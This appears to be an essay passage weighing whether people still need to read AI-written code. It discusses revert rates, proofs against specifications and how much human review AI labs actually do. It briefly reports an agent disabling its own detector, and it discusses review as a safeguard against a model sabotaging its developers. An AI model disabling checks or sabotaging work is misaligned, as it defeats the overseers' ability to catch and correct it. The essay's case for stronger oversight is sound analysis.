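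The Claude Code team hasn't gone as far, but Wang makes a similar argument, that whether a person read the code is "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in their head. The team releases changes gradually, starting with Anthropic's own staff, and can quickly switch off or undo a bad one. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%.

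That is encouraging, and it suggests that reading every line is not essential. But the models also improved during those months, so the new process may not be the only cause. Reverts also measure only the faults that somebody noticed.

People can learn only so much from watching software work. To be 95% confident that a program fails in fewer than one in 10,000 uses, they would need to see about 30,000 uses without a failure, because a program that failed that often would have only a 5% chance of getting through them all. A popular tool reaches that number quickly, but the result applies only if future uses resemble past ones, and attackers look for uses that don't. One of the bugs that paddo's second model caught let a file path escape its folder if it contained slashes written in a special code. Ordinary users might never type such a path, so months of successful use might not have exposed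 the bug.

Gradual release also requires mistakes to be easy to undo. The missile shield Parnas wrote about had to work the first time, and a fast rollback can't make a file private again once a stranger has read it.

If people stopped reading code, there would be less reason to write it in languages designed for them. A model could produce processor instructions directly, or use its own compact notation, and perhaps save time and computing power. Monperrus would have accepted this for temporary repairs that were checked automatically, but not for code that people had to maintain.

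There are reasons to be cautious about abandoning readable code, even if no person reads it from day to day. Language models might lose some of the benefit of imitating sensible programmers if they wrote in an unfamiliar notation, and AI reviewers also use names and comments. People also need to find out what happened when something goes wrong. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes an agent that had disabled its detector, which the researchers discovered because they could read its edits. Readable code allows this kind of investigation even if it usually goes unread, and since models now write readable code by default, keeping it readable takes fairly little effort.

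### Proving the code and reading the specification

The remaining response is to have a machine prove that the code meets a specification, so people need to read only the specification. Eisele (2026) argues in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap* that people working with coding agents need to specify enough to make correctness checkable.

Writing proofs once took far too much work to keep up with code written by agents. The seL4 operating-system kernel needed about 23 lines of proof for every line of code. At that ratio, an engineer whose agents wrote 4,500 lines a day would need more than 100,000 lines of proof a day, which a computer could check but nobody could read.

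Language models have begun to write such proofs, including those for the compression library zlib and Philipp's security software. These projects had advantages that most software lacks. A compression library's job is easy to state, and an encryption scheme comes with a published standard and official tests.

Two of the bugs in paddo's list show how much depends on the specification. The file bug would be a good candidate for proof because the rule "no request may read a file outside the user's own folder" is short and clearly important. The rule applies whatever else the program does, so a team could write it once and have a machine check every later change against it. The proof would have to cover how the computer interprets encoded slashes, but people reading the rule wouldn't need to think about them.

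The refund bug is harder. Suppose the specification requires the program to pay every refund customers are owed. A program that pays some refunds twice meets this requirement, so somebody has to add that it must pay each refund only once. Even then, the proof depends on assumptions about the outside payment service. If the service pays a refund but its reply gets lost, the program may try again. A proof based on the assumption that a missing reply means a failed payment would be valid, but customers would still receive their money twice.

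A reviewer could notice either mistake, but the method saves reading only when the specification is much shorter than the code. For a shopping site or a word processor, a full specification might be almost as long as the program, and Parnas's difficulty in writing one would remain. If a model also writes the specifications, people may start skimming those instead.

Teams can limit proofs to the short rules that matter most, such as who may read which files, and test the rest. They can keep human reviewers for the places where it is hard to say what the program should do, because a verifier can't decide that.

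### What laboratories claim about human review

AI companies have a particular reason to care about this, because they use AI-written code to build their next models. Bodkin and colleagues report that when Anthropic measured its own automation in August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work. This means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the work.

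Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on how often people step in to correct their agents. The figures don't separate corrections by people who had read the code from corrections by people who, like Karpathy, had seen only an error message. Bodkin and colleagues found no leading laboratory that published a measure of how well its staff understood what their agents had written, or that promised to stop if that understanding fell too low.

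Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that there was no real choice but to have another copy of the model read the first one's output, and that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are individual accounts and may not describe the most sensitive parts of the companies' work.

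Anthropic's official position is more careful, but it doesn't promise that a person will read each change. According to paddo, an agent's approval never counts as a person's, and changes to billing or to Claude Code's automatic updates always need a human. But the Claude Code team's stated goal is for most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the one who submitted the change. Anthropic's training material for customers describes a stricter arrangement, in which a person responsible for the code must approve a change even after an AI review. The difference may be justified, since few customers have Anthropic's layers of testing and gradual release, but it means that "a human approved it" can refer to very different amounts of checking.

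This matters for safety arguments that rely on human review as a safeguard against a model that might sabotage its developers' work. A company that makes such an argument should be able to show how many changes people read, how long they spent, and how often they caught faults planted to test them. The Claude Code team's good record on reverts is not a substitute for that evidence. A bad update to a coding tool is usually easy to withdraw, but if a flaw in training code affects a finished model, the company may have to retrain it, or may never notice the flaw.
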